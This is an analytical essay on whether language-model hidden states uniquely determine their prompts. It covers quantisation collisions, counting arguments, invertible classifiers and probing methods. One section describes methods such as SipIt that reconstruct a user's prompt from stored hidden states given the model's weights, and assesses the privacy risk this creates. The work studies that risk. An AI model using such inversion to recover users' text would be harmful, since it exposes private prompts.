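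A state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so $\sqrt{d} = 64$. With the smallest distances in the table above, the condition allows a step of about 0.01 in the last layer but only 0.000016 in the first. This limit is cautious because it covers the case where the rounding errors in all 4,096 coordinates push two states directly towards each other, which rarely happens.

von Strauss then rounded the stored states of the trained models. For each layer, he found the largest absolute value $R$ of any coordinate and divided the range from $-R$ to $R$ into about $2^b$ equal steps, where $b$ is the number of bits. With 8 bits there were no collisions. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

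A few very large coordinates can make this kind of rounding coarse. If the largest coordinate in a layer is 150, the 4-bit step is $300/15 = 20$, and every coordinate between −10 and 10 becomes zero. Two states then collide unless they differ enough in their larger coordinates. Von Strauss notes that using a separate scale for each coordinate, or ignoring the most extreme values, might reduce the distortion.

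For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the safety condition is roughly $R < 2m$ at 8 bits and $R < m/8$ at 4 bits. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition is consistent with the absence of collisions, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. But he estimated $m$ using the 1% value rather than the smallest distance, so this check does not guarantee that the closest pairs stay distinct at 8 bits.

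### Rounding the weights

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the models' weights and left the states unrounded. They found no collisions, even with 4-bit weights. The smallest last-layer distances over their sample were:

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Ratio of 4-bit to 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 | 1.5 |
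| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 | 2.1 |

They write that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance. This is true of all three models at 8 bits, but only of Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. With the smaller full-precision value of 0.620, it would also be true of Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, but not of Mistral-7B. The distances are not scaled by the length of the states, so the increase may only mean that the states became longer.

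Rounding a model's states can merge states that rounding its weights would leave distinct. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 0.37, so the inputs 2 and 3 give the states 0.74 and 1.11. Rounding the weight to 0.4 changes the states to 0.8 and 1.2, which are still different. Rounding the original states to whole numbers turns both into 1.

Rounding the weights produces another model of the same kind, whose states can still take finely spaced values. This may move two states closer together or farther apart, but it doesn't generally make them coincide, though it can if, for instance, two tokens end up with the same embedding. Rounding the states merges all those that fall in the same small box. The theorem covers neither case, because the possible rounded weights form a set of measure zero and rounding the states is not an analytic operation.

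von Strauss rounded the states only after the model had finished running. A system that rounds them between layers could behave differently. Two prompts whose last-token states become equal in one layer may separate again in the next, because the last position also receives information from earlier positions, whose states may still differ. On the other hand, the rounding errors in each layer also affect all the later ones.

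### Why collisions must exist at finite precision

A computer can store only finitely many different states. In Llama-3.1-8B, a state has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or $2^{16.97}$, so there are about $2^{16.97k}$ prompts of $k$ tokens. From $k = 3{,}863$ on, there are more prompts than states, so at least two prompts must have the same last-token state. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, so these collisions occur among inputs it can receive.

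GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its states have 768 coordinates. At 16 bits per coordinate, collisions must exist among prompts of 787 tokens or more, which is below the model's limit of 1,024. At 32 bits, that length rises to 1,574, so the argument no longer forces collisions within the limit. This does not contradict the theorem, which treats the states as exact real numbers.

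GPT-2 has about $10^{4814}$ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens but at most $10^{3699}$ states at 16 bits, so collisions must exist, with an average of at least $10^{1115}$ prompts per state. A random search would still almost certainly not find one. If the states were spread evenly over all possible values, a random pair of prompts would collide with probability about $10^{-3699}$. A real model's states are far less evenly spread, but even if they varied only as much as random 64-bit numbers, the probability of any collision among 5 billion pairs would be about 3 in 10 billion.

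Most of the prompts in this count are meaningless strings of tokens, and ordinary text has far fewer plausible continuations. If there were about 16 plausible continuations at each token, texts would have to be 3,072 tokens long, three times GPT-2 Small's limit, before they outnumbered the states available at 16 bits. Counting therefore does not show that two ordinary texts collide in GPT-2. The 1,713 collisions at 4 bits happened because the rounding was coarse compared with the distances between the states. Counting does not explain them either, since 100,000 prompts are far fewer than the available states.

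The argument applies only to a single state. If the states at all positions are available, each additional token in GPT-2 Small adds 12,288 bits of state but less than 16 bits of text, so the number of possible prompts never exceeds the number of possible sequences of states.

### Long prompts whose states converge

Rounding is most likely to merge prompts whose states are already close. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such prompts, each pair consisting of a prompt of $n$ tokens and the same prompt with its last token repeated once. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last-token states of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as $n$ grows.

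Rounding can make different prompts collide because attention takes weighted averages. Suppose a prompt consists of $n$ ones followed by a zero, and the last position averages all the digits. The average is $n/(n+1)$, or $n/(n+2)$ if there is a second zero. For $n = 10$, these are 0.909 and 0.833. For $n = 2000$, they are 0.9995 and 0.9990. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, has no numbers between about 0.996 and 1, so both averages round to 1. The last token's own vector doesn't distinguish the prompts either, because both end in a zero.

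In a real model the attention weights are unequal, but the effect of one extra token on the average still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The states of two such prompts may differ at every length, in line with the theorem, and still be too close to distinguish at the computer's numerical precision.

Barbero and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, a row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. It started to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. Under causal attention, an early token can influence the states at all later positions, so its information can reach the last position by many more routes than a late token's can.

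Hinting that the answer was not necessarily a one also helped, as did replacing the row of ones with alternating ones and zeros. These errors don't show that two states were equal, because a model can fail to use a difference between its states. Barbero and colleagues therefore also examined the states of an open model, Gemma 7B. They report that low precision can cause the problem even in relatively short sequences.

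Later measurements on ordinary text do not show a general collapse. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts grows over the first few tokens and then levels off. Von Strauss found that relative distances to the nearest state are fairly stable between 16 and 512 tokens. Neither result conflicts with the theorem about repeated tokens, since two randomly sampled texts usually differ in many places. But the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found do resemble the pairs in that theorem, because they differed only in extra line breaks at the end.

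### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed SipIt, a method for recovering a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. Since no state depends on later tokens, SipIt works from left to right, trying candidates for one token at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, the secret prompt is "a b", and its two states are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$. SipIt first runs the model on each token alone:

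| Candidate | State at position 1 |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) |
| b | (4, 0) |
| c | (0, 3) |

Only a matches the first state. SipIt then keeps a and tries each token after it:

| Candidate | State at position 2 |
|---|---|
| a a | (1, 1) |
| a b | (1, 3) |
| a c | (5, 1) |

Only "a b" matches the second state, so the prompt is "a b". The search takes at most three trials per position, or six in total, while there are nine possible two-token prompts. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, SipIt needs at most about a million trials, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

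SipIt also tolerates some noise. At position 2, the closest candidate states are $(1, 1)$ for "a a" and $(1, 3)$ for "a b". They are 2 apart, so an observed state less than 1 from the true one is closer to it than to any other candidate. For example, if the true text is "a b", an observed state of $(1.3, 2.6)$ is 0.5 from the true state and about 1.6 from that of "a a". But $(1, 1.9)$ is 1.1 from the true state and only 0.9 from that of "a a", so SipIt could accept the wrong token. It would then compare every later state with candidates that begin with the wrong text.

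In general, the error at each position must be less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates there. To estimate this distance in GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100 prompts and separately added each of the same 1,000 tokens to the end of every prompt. The smallest distance between the resulting states, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last. It would probably be smaller with the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

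Trying tokens in random order is slow, so SipIt uses gradients to decide which to try first. It starts with a vector that stands in for the missing token's embedding and changes it to bring the model's state closer to the observed one. It then tries the untested token whose embedding is closest to the changed vector. If the resulting state does not match, it changes the vector again and tries another token. The gradients affect only the order of the trials, so SipIt still tests the whole vocabulary if necessary.

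Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token in each of these tests:

| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 28 s |
| GPT-2 Small, random order | 100 | 20 | 3,890 s |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 50 | 100 | 129 s |
| GPT-2, random tokens | 50 | 100 | 107 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 s |

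The gradients made the search about 140 times faster on GPT-2 Small. For each token, SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 tokens in Mistral-7B and 270 in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues present these two tests as evidence that SipIt is robust to noise. However, if the search used the same rounded weights that produced the states, the tests involved no noise.

The theorem implies that the last-token state alone almost surely determines the prompt, but SipIt's success is little evidence of how easily one could recover the prompt from that state. SipIt uses the states at all positions, so it has to find only one missing token from each state, given the text before it. With the last state alone, all the tokens would be missing at once, and trying one token at a time would no longer work. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. In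 practice, though, a server that receives or stores hidden states often has them for every position, and SipIt then applies.

### Searching among continuous embeddings

Słowikowski and Majewski also recover prompts from left to right, using the last-layer states at all positions of GPT-2 Small. For each token, their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state is close to the observed one, without testing any real tokens. It then takes the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the vector and tests them in order of distance, accepting the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it accepts the closest one.

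With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, this method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly, which corresponds to an error rate of about 4% per token. With up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts.

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the number of adjustments had also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 adjustments and still only 2,000 candidates, the rate was about 84%. The tests used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the extra adjustments account for about half of the improvement.

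The tokens the method misses are mostly common function words, such as "the" or "of", that the tokeniser stores with a preceding space. Their embeddings lie in a crowded region, so many other tokens may be closer to the final vector than the right one. The method recovers content words almost perfectly.

When the method accepts a wrong token, the model's state differs measurably from the observed one, so these failures are not collisions. Słowikowski and Majewski added up these differences over each prompt, and the totals were about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with an error than for prompts recovered exactly. Someone using the method can therefore tell when it has failed, and where, without knowing the original text.

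The failures show that the search is harder among continuous vectors than among tokens. In some cases, the search found a continuous vector that closely reproduced the observed state but was not near the embedding of the right token. Słowikowski and Majewski take this as a sign that the state barely changes over some regions of the embedding space.

SipIt recovered all 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the methods. It took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 and 30.6 seconds for their two settings. It is faster because it tests a real token after every adjustment and stops as soon as one matches.

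## What injectivity says about information and invariance

If a deterministic map sends different inputs to different outputs, the output determines the input and therefore every property of the input. If a language model is injective, its last-token state determines the prompt's length, its language, its seventh word and whether it contains a spelling mistake.

Information theory puts this in terms of entropy. The entropy $H(X)$ of a random input $X$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify the input. The mutual information

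$$I(X; Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

is the number of those bits that knowing $Y$ saves. If $Y = f(X)$ and $f$ is injective on a discrete set, then $H(X \mid Y) = 0$ and $I(X; Y) = H(X)$. For example, eight equally likely prompts have an entropy of 3 bits, and an injective map keeps all 3. If a map merges two of the prompts and keeps the others apart, their shared output leaves one bit unresolved. That output occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is 2.75 bits.

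An injective map $f$ also preserves all the information that the input $X$ contains about any label $y$, even if the input only partly determines the label, so $I(y; f(X)) = I(y; X)$.

For continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and output is less useful. If $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1, both $I(X; X)$ and $I(X; |X|)$ are infinite, although the absolute value loses the sign. The mutual information with a discrete label remains finite, and it shows the loss when the label is the sign, because $X$ carries one bit about the sign and $|X|$ carries none.

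### How little this distinguishes

Every layer of an injective model has the same mutual information with the prompt. Von Strauss proves that, for almost all parameters, the last-token state at every layer determines the prompt. So if someone finds that layer 20 has "more information" about grammar than layer 5, the difference must be in how easily some decoder can extract that information.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove injectivity for random weights and show that training preserves it. An untrained model therefore keeps as much information about its prompts, in this sense, as a trained one.

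A hash function can also preserve information about its input. The standard hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits that look random. For 100,000 different texts, the probability of any collision is about $4 \times 10^{-68}$, so the hashes almost certainly determine which of the texts was the input. But texts that differ by a comma have unrelated hashes, and the only known way to tell from a hash whether the text is in French is to guess the text and check.

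A single number can be enough to tell finitely many points apart. For example, projecting the four points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ onto the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ and gives four different values, 0, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.4. Only the horizontal, the vertical and the two diagonal directions merge any of these points, so a random direction almost surely keeps them distinct. The same argument works for any finite set of points in any dimension, because only a measure-zero set of directions merges any given pair. The transformer theorem has the same form, with parameters in place of directions.

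The projection keeps both coordinates but makes the second harder to read. In the plane, a threshold on the matching axis reads off either coordinate. On the line, a threshold of 0.7 still separates the points by their first coordinate, but no single threshold can read off the second, because it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 from left to right.

A projection onto a line also crowds the points together. If 100,000 points land at random on an interval of length 1, the average gap is about $10^{-5}$ and the smallest is about $10^{-10}$. The separation margin distinguishes this projection from a map that keeps outputs well apart.

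A large margin still doesn't show that representations have meaningful structure. Suppose we assign each of 100,000 prompts its own random vector with 768 coordinates, the size of a GPT-2 Small state. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the closest two are about 1.2 vector lengths apart. In the small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained, the corresponding distance was about 0.2, even after setting aside the closest 1% of prompts. The random vectors separate prompts better, although they are unrelated to what the prompts mean. Von Strauss suggests comparing trained models with random embeddings and untrained transformers, but leaves this to future work.

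### Invariance as a matter of degree

A map is exactly invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves the output the same. An injective map is never exactly invariant to any change, but the resulting difference in output can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose an image has two features, its subject $a$ and its brightness $b$, each between 0 and 1, and a network sends $(a, b)$ to $(100a, b)$. Changing the brightness from 0 to 1 moves the output by 1, which is only 3% of the typical distance of about 33 between the outputs of two random images. The same change moves the input by almost twice the typical distance of 0.52 between two random inputs.

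The lower Lipschitz constant of this map is 1, which on its own suggests no invariance at all. It depends on the scale of the outputs, and multiplying them all by 1,000 would raise it to 1,000 without making brightness any more prominent. A better measure of invariance is the relative displacement

$$\rho(x, x') = \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the outputs of two random inputs. Exact invariance means $\rho = 0$. Injectivity says only that $\rho$ is never zero for different inputs, which leaves room for $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-20}$. One can also divide the lower Lipschitz constant by the largest factor by which the map stretches any distance, which gives $1/100$ here.

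Whether a small displacement matters depends on the computation that follows. A later layer could restore the brightness by multiplying the second coordinate by 100, but rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 would remove it permanently. Barbero and colleagues conclude from their theorem about repeated tokens that a model cannot respond differently to two prompts whose states are arbitrarily close. In exact arithmetic, the next-token probabilities could still differ very slightly, so the conclusion depends on rounding or on a rule such as always choosing the most likely token.

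### Classifiers that lose nothing before the last step

A common explanation for the success of image classifiers was that each layer discards some information irrelevant to the label, such as an object's exact position. One version, the information bottleneck principle, holds that an ideal representation has as little mutual information with the input as possible while keeping what predicts the label. The difficulty of recovering images from the hidden layers of trained networks seemed to support this explanation.

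Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether the loss is necessary by building a classifier that cannot lose anything until its final step. Each block splits its input into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and outputs

$$(\tilde{x},\; x + F(\tilde{x})),$$

where $F$ is a small convolutional network. To invert the block, one reads off $\tilde{x}$, computes $F(\tilde{x})$ again and subtracts it. $F$ itself may have any number of collisions. For example, if $F(t) = t^2$, the input $(5, -2)$ gives $(-2, 9)$, and subtracting $(-2)^2$ from 9 returns the 5.

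Ordinary networks also shrink the image with pooling or by skipping positions, which can lose information. i-RevNet instead moves each $2 \times 2$ square of positions into four channels at one position, so the image gets smaller while the total number of values stays the same. i-RevNet loses information only in the final step, which averages each channel over all positions, applies ReLU and computes 1,000 class scores with a linear map.

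Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. One first pads its input with zeros to make the layers wider, so it is injective but does not reach every possible output. The other keeps the same number of values throughout and is bijective, meaning it is injective and reaches every possible output.

| Network | Parameters | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 26 million | 24.7% |
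| RevNet, 56 layers | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, injective | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 29 million | 26.7% |

The injective version matched the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet but used about seven times as many parameters. The bijective version had a similar number of parameters to an ordinary RevNet, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points higher. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information before the last step, though these designs needed more parameters or made more errors. The experiment does not show that ordinary networks keep all the information in their inputs.

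The bijective network is also nearly invariant to small changes in most input directions. Jacobsen and colleagues computed the singular values of its local linear approximation at a typical photograph, which can vary in about 150,000 independent directions. The 1,000 largest singular values accounted for 80% of the sum of squares, and the 10,000 largest for 97%. The other 140,000 or so directions share the remaining 3%, so the network stretches them, in root mean square, only about a sixtieth as much as the leading 1,000.

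The explicit inverse nevertheless recovered ImageNet photographs with an average relative error of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. This was possible because it started from the stored output, which had only tiny rounding errors. Adding noise to that output could change the recovered image much more.

Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that the network succeeds by shrinking some of the variation in its inputs rather than discarding it. They trained simple classifiers on the values at each depth, using photographs from 100 classes, and accuracy rose steadily with depth, much as in an ordinary ResNet. When they kept only the directions in which the last layer's values varied most, accuracy fell significantly only at 200 directions or fewer. The class information had moved into a few directions with large variation, while the rest of the information about the image remained in the others at a smaller scale.

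*PIE* (2021), a later paper on invertible networks, points out that i-RevNet does not compress its data. The i-RevNet results therefore do not show that a network can classify well from a short code that also determines the image.

### Different images with the same class scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, removed the final linear map as well. In their network, 1,000 of the output values are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest. The full output determines the image exactly. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, while two standard networks, VGG19 and an 18-layer ResNet, misclassified 28.7% and 30.4%.

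This design makes it easy to see what the class scores leave out. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with the ignored values from another and ran the network backwards. The result had exactly the class scores of the first image but looked like the second. They could pair the content of almost any image with any set of scores this way. An ordinary 152-layer ResNet has no inverse to run, so they searched with gradient descent instead, and again found images that looked different but had approximately equal scores.

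They also found this invariance in a much simpler task, telling whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the ignored values, did not have this weakness, so the network had kept relevant information that its predictions didn't use.

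The paper attributes this to the usual training objective. Write $z_s$ for the class scores and $z_n$ for the ignored values. Since the network is bijective,

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

Suppose the label is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, and in the training images either fur texture or body shape alone determines it. If $z_s$ depends only on texture, the first term is the full 1 bit and the second is zero. The training objective then doesn't reward including shape in $z_s$, and the classifier misclassifies a cat with a dog's fur.

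Jacobsen and colleagues therefore train another classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and train the network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about shape out of $z_n$, and because the network is bijective, the information can only move into the class scores $z_s$. They prove that if $z_n$ carries no information about the label in training, $z_s$ also keeps all of that information on altered images. The proof assumes that altering the images does not make $z_n$ more informative about the label, and that knowing $z_n$ does not make $z_s$ more informative about it.

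So the same network can preserve all the information about an image in its full output and discard nearly all of it in its class scores. The map from images to the full output is injective, but the map from images to class scores is not.

### Collisions that the data never reach

The map to class scores may still be injective on a dataset. If no two of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set have exactly the same 1,000 scores, which is very likely, the scores determine which image the network received. On that set, they carry the full $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits of mutual information with the image, even though an image's whole content can change while its scores stay fixed.

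As with the projection onto a line, the reason is that collisions are easy to avoid on a finite set. A generic linear map from 784 pixels to 100 numbers merges two inputs in $\mathbb{R}^{784}$ whenever their difference lies in a particular 684-dimensional subspace, and the difference between two real digit images almost never does.

A stronger statement would also cover inputs that nobody has collected yet. If the possible images form a smooth surface of at most 49 dimensions, 100 numbers are generically enough to tell them apart, as with the random linear maps that Puthawala and colleagues insert between networks. But someone who wants to fool a network can choose an input outside that surface. Behrmann and colleagues produced identical first-layer outputs using an altered digit that was not in the dataset either. Injectivity on the data therefore matters for ordinary use but offers little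 protection against inputs constructed to collide.

### What a reconstructed input shows

Researchers often study a representation by searching for an input that produces it. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a well-known form of this in *Understanding deep image representations by inverting them* (2015). One starts from some image and uses gradient descent to make its representation match a given one, usually with a penalty for images that look unnatural. In general, the search minimises

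$$\|f(x) - y\|^2 + \lambda R(x),$$

where $y$ is the observed representation and the penalty $R$, called a prior, is smaller for more plausible inputs.

If $f$ has collisions, the prior determines which of the matching inputs the search returns. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ and the true input is $(3, 1)$, so the output is 4. With a prior that favours short vectors, the search returns about $(2, 2)$. With one that favours vectors with many zeros, it returns $(4, 0)$ or $(0, 4)$. The representation determines only the sum, and the rest of the answer comes from the prior.

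Injectivity does not remove the problem if the inverse is unstable. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2,\; 0.001(x_1 - x_2)).$$

This map is injective, and $(3, 1)$ gives $(4, 0.002)$. With the squared length as the prior and $\lambda = 0.001$, the search still returns about $(2, 2)$, because making the two coordinates equal reduces the penalty by much more than it worsens the fit. The true difference reappears only when $\lambda$ is far below $10^{-6}$. For example, $\lambda = 10^{-8}$ gives $(2.995, 1.005)$. But such a weak prior makes the result sensitive to noise. An error of 0.002 in the second output can change the answer to $(2, 2)$ or $(4, 0)$.

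A sharp reconstruction may therefore contain detail that did not come from the representation, and a blurred one may omit detail that the representation contains. Repeating the search with different priors and starting points helps identify which details depend on those choices.

The prior can also be a trained language model. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) decoded text from a single last-token state. A small adapter network, trained on 640,000 Wikipedia passages paired with their states, turned the state into input embeddings for a decoder language model, which then generated the text. On 16-token passages, the method recovered about half of the tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder, word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for states from Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B itself. Scores for matching the topic were between 0.86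 and 0.92.

A fluent decoder can fill gaps with plausible words, so some of the recovered text may come from its prior over Wikipedia text. Zhao and colleagues tested this by checking how closely the output followed the particular state, and concluded that the states influence the output more than the decoder's prior does.

If the model is injective, the state determines a long text as well as a short one, apart from the limits of numerical precision. The fall in token recovery for longer texts, which they describe as an information bottleneck, therefore mainly shows how much this decoder can extract. Their other results fit this reading. Word overlap ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 across five decoders given the same states from one layer of Mistral-7B, and training the adapter on more passages improved every score, although the information in the states had not changed.

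### Whether stored hidden states amount to the user's text

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". They argue that any system that stores or transmits these states is in effect handling the user's text, so the data-protection obligations that apply to the text should also apply to the states. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that GPT-2's last-layer states are "as sensitive as the original text".

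The theorem by itself gives this limited support. It shows that exact states almost surely correspond to one prompt, but a hash of a text has the same property. Hashes that determine their inputs can still differ in how many guesses it takes to find those inputs. Anyone can recover a four-digit PIN from its hash by trying all 10,000 possibilities, while a long private letter is practically impossible to recover from its hash.

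The number of guesses needed to recover a prompt from hidden states depends on which states someone has and whether they also have the model's weights. Someone with the weights and the states at every position can use SipIt to guess one token at a time. SipIt recovered every token in the accuracy tests, and Nikolaou and colleagues also timed it on prompts of up to 200 tokens. The experiments strongly support the privacy claim when someone has this access. Any company that stores full hidden states from its own model has it, as does anyone who intercepts such states from a model with public weights.

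Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked key-value cache as one way to obtain the hidden states. Such a cache stores the keys and values that attention computes from the hidden states, not the states themselves. The same search should work on these whenever different candidate tokens give different keys or values, though the reported tests used hidden states.

The evidence is weaker when only the last-token state is available. SipIt does not work then, and the method of Zhao and colleagues recovers about half of a short text. That could still expose a name or a diagnosis, so anyone who stores such states should not treat them as anonymous. But calling them the user's verbatim text goes beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Recovery is harder still for someone who has a state but cannot run the model, since both methods rely on states that the model computes for known text.

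Limited precision is a weak defence against prompt recovery, because SipIt tolerates small errors. Even where rounding destroys injectivity, it may protect few people. Von Strauss found 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, but these involved at most 3,426 of his 100,000 texts, and every other text still had a unique state. Partial recovery does not require injectivity, because someone can still learn what two prompts are about from a state they share.

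Nikolaou and colleagues contrast their conclusion with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data. They acknowledge that the opinion concerns training data and the weights, while their conclusion concerns the states a model computes from a user's prompt. The injectivity theorem is about different prompts given to a model with fixed weights, so it has no bearing on whether someone could recover training data from those weights.

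## What injectivity means for probes and causal claims

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information cannot explain a failed probe, and that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". They are right about failed probes under the theorem's conditions, but then a probe's score can never be evidence about whether a state contains information about the prompt. Their claim about causal analyses is harder to defend, because a proof that assumes injectivity shows that one kind of causal analysis can confirm almost any hypothesis.

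### What a failed probe rules out

Missing information can still explain why a probe fails in two cases. First, under causal attention, the state at position 3 does not depend on the seventh word, so no probe can find that word there. Second, the prompt may not contain the answer. For example, a probe may fail to tell whether the author of a text is left-handed because the text doesn't reveal it, and the state cannot contain more information than the text.

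Otherwise, a probe's success depends on how the state arranges the information, how large the relevant differences are compared with the noise, and how many labelled examples the probe learns from. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, measured such differences in a small network that receives four short vectors and decides whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. They found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs. At the input, the closest pair with the same answer was 0.085 apart, and the closest pair with different answers was 0.17 apart. In the third layer, these distances were about 0.0003 and 0.09. The network had kept the inputs distinct while making the answer far easier to read than the other details.

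### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders. A decoder $f$ takes a representation $x$ and gives each possible label $y$ a probability $f[x](y)$. The smallest average loss that the family can achieve is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

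Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ be the same quantity for decoders that do not see the representation. The usable information is the improvement that the representation allows:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Usable information is never negative, because the family must include decoders that ignore $x$. If the family includes every possible decoder, it equals mutual information.

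Suppose the representation consists of three fair random bits and the label is their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The bits determine the parity, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The usable information is exactly zero if the decoders are logistic probes, which compute a score $w \cdot x + b$ and convert it into a probability. With $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, a probe gives both labels a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. Parity is independent of each single bit, so a small change to any weight leaves the loss the same to first order. The loss is convex in the weights, so this point is its minimum.

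A slightly larger decoder succeeds. If $s$ is the sum of the three bits, then

$$s - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for $s = 0, 1, 2$ and 3. A family that includes small ReLU networks can therefore extract the full bit.

Accuracy can be a poor guide to usable information. A rule that answers "odd" when $s$ is at most 1 is right for six of the eight inputs. But a logistic probe that follows this rule is most confident at $s = 0$ and $s = 3$, where it is wrong, and the log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

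If the next layer computes the parity and adds it to the state as a fourth number, a logistic probe can read it directly. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit because processing can never raise it (the data processing inequality). Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted one, but people can use only the decrypted one.

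The size of the family also affects how many examples a probe needs. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from $N$ examples. For typical families the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it is larger for more complex families. A large probe trained on few examples may therefore miss information that its family could extract.

### Control tasks and the capacity of probes

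An injective state is a lossless representation of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already noted in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough training data, can learn any task from such a representation. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the model organises its states.

Even linear probes can memorise many labels. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier on 768-dimensional states, the size used in GPT-2 Small, can usually fit random labels on up to about 1,500 examples if the states are in general position. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore little evidence of structure. Testing on new sentences helps, but they contain the same words, so a probe can still score well by memorising a label for each word.

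Hewitt and Liang measured this memorisation with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and every occurrence of the word kept that tag whatever its context. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, were:

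| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains only 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 20 on the random ones, so its small advantage may come from memorisation. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help. Using few hidden neurons helped, as did some settings of weight decay, which penalises large weights.

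Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because a word's identity is easier to read there.

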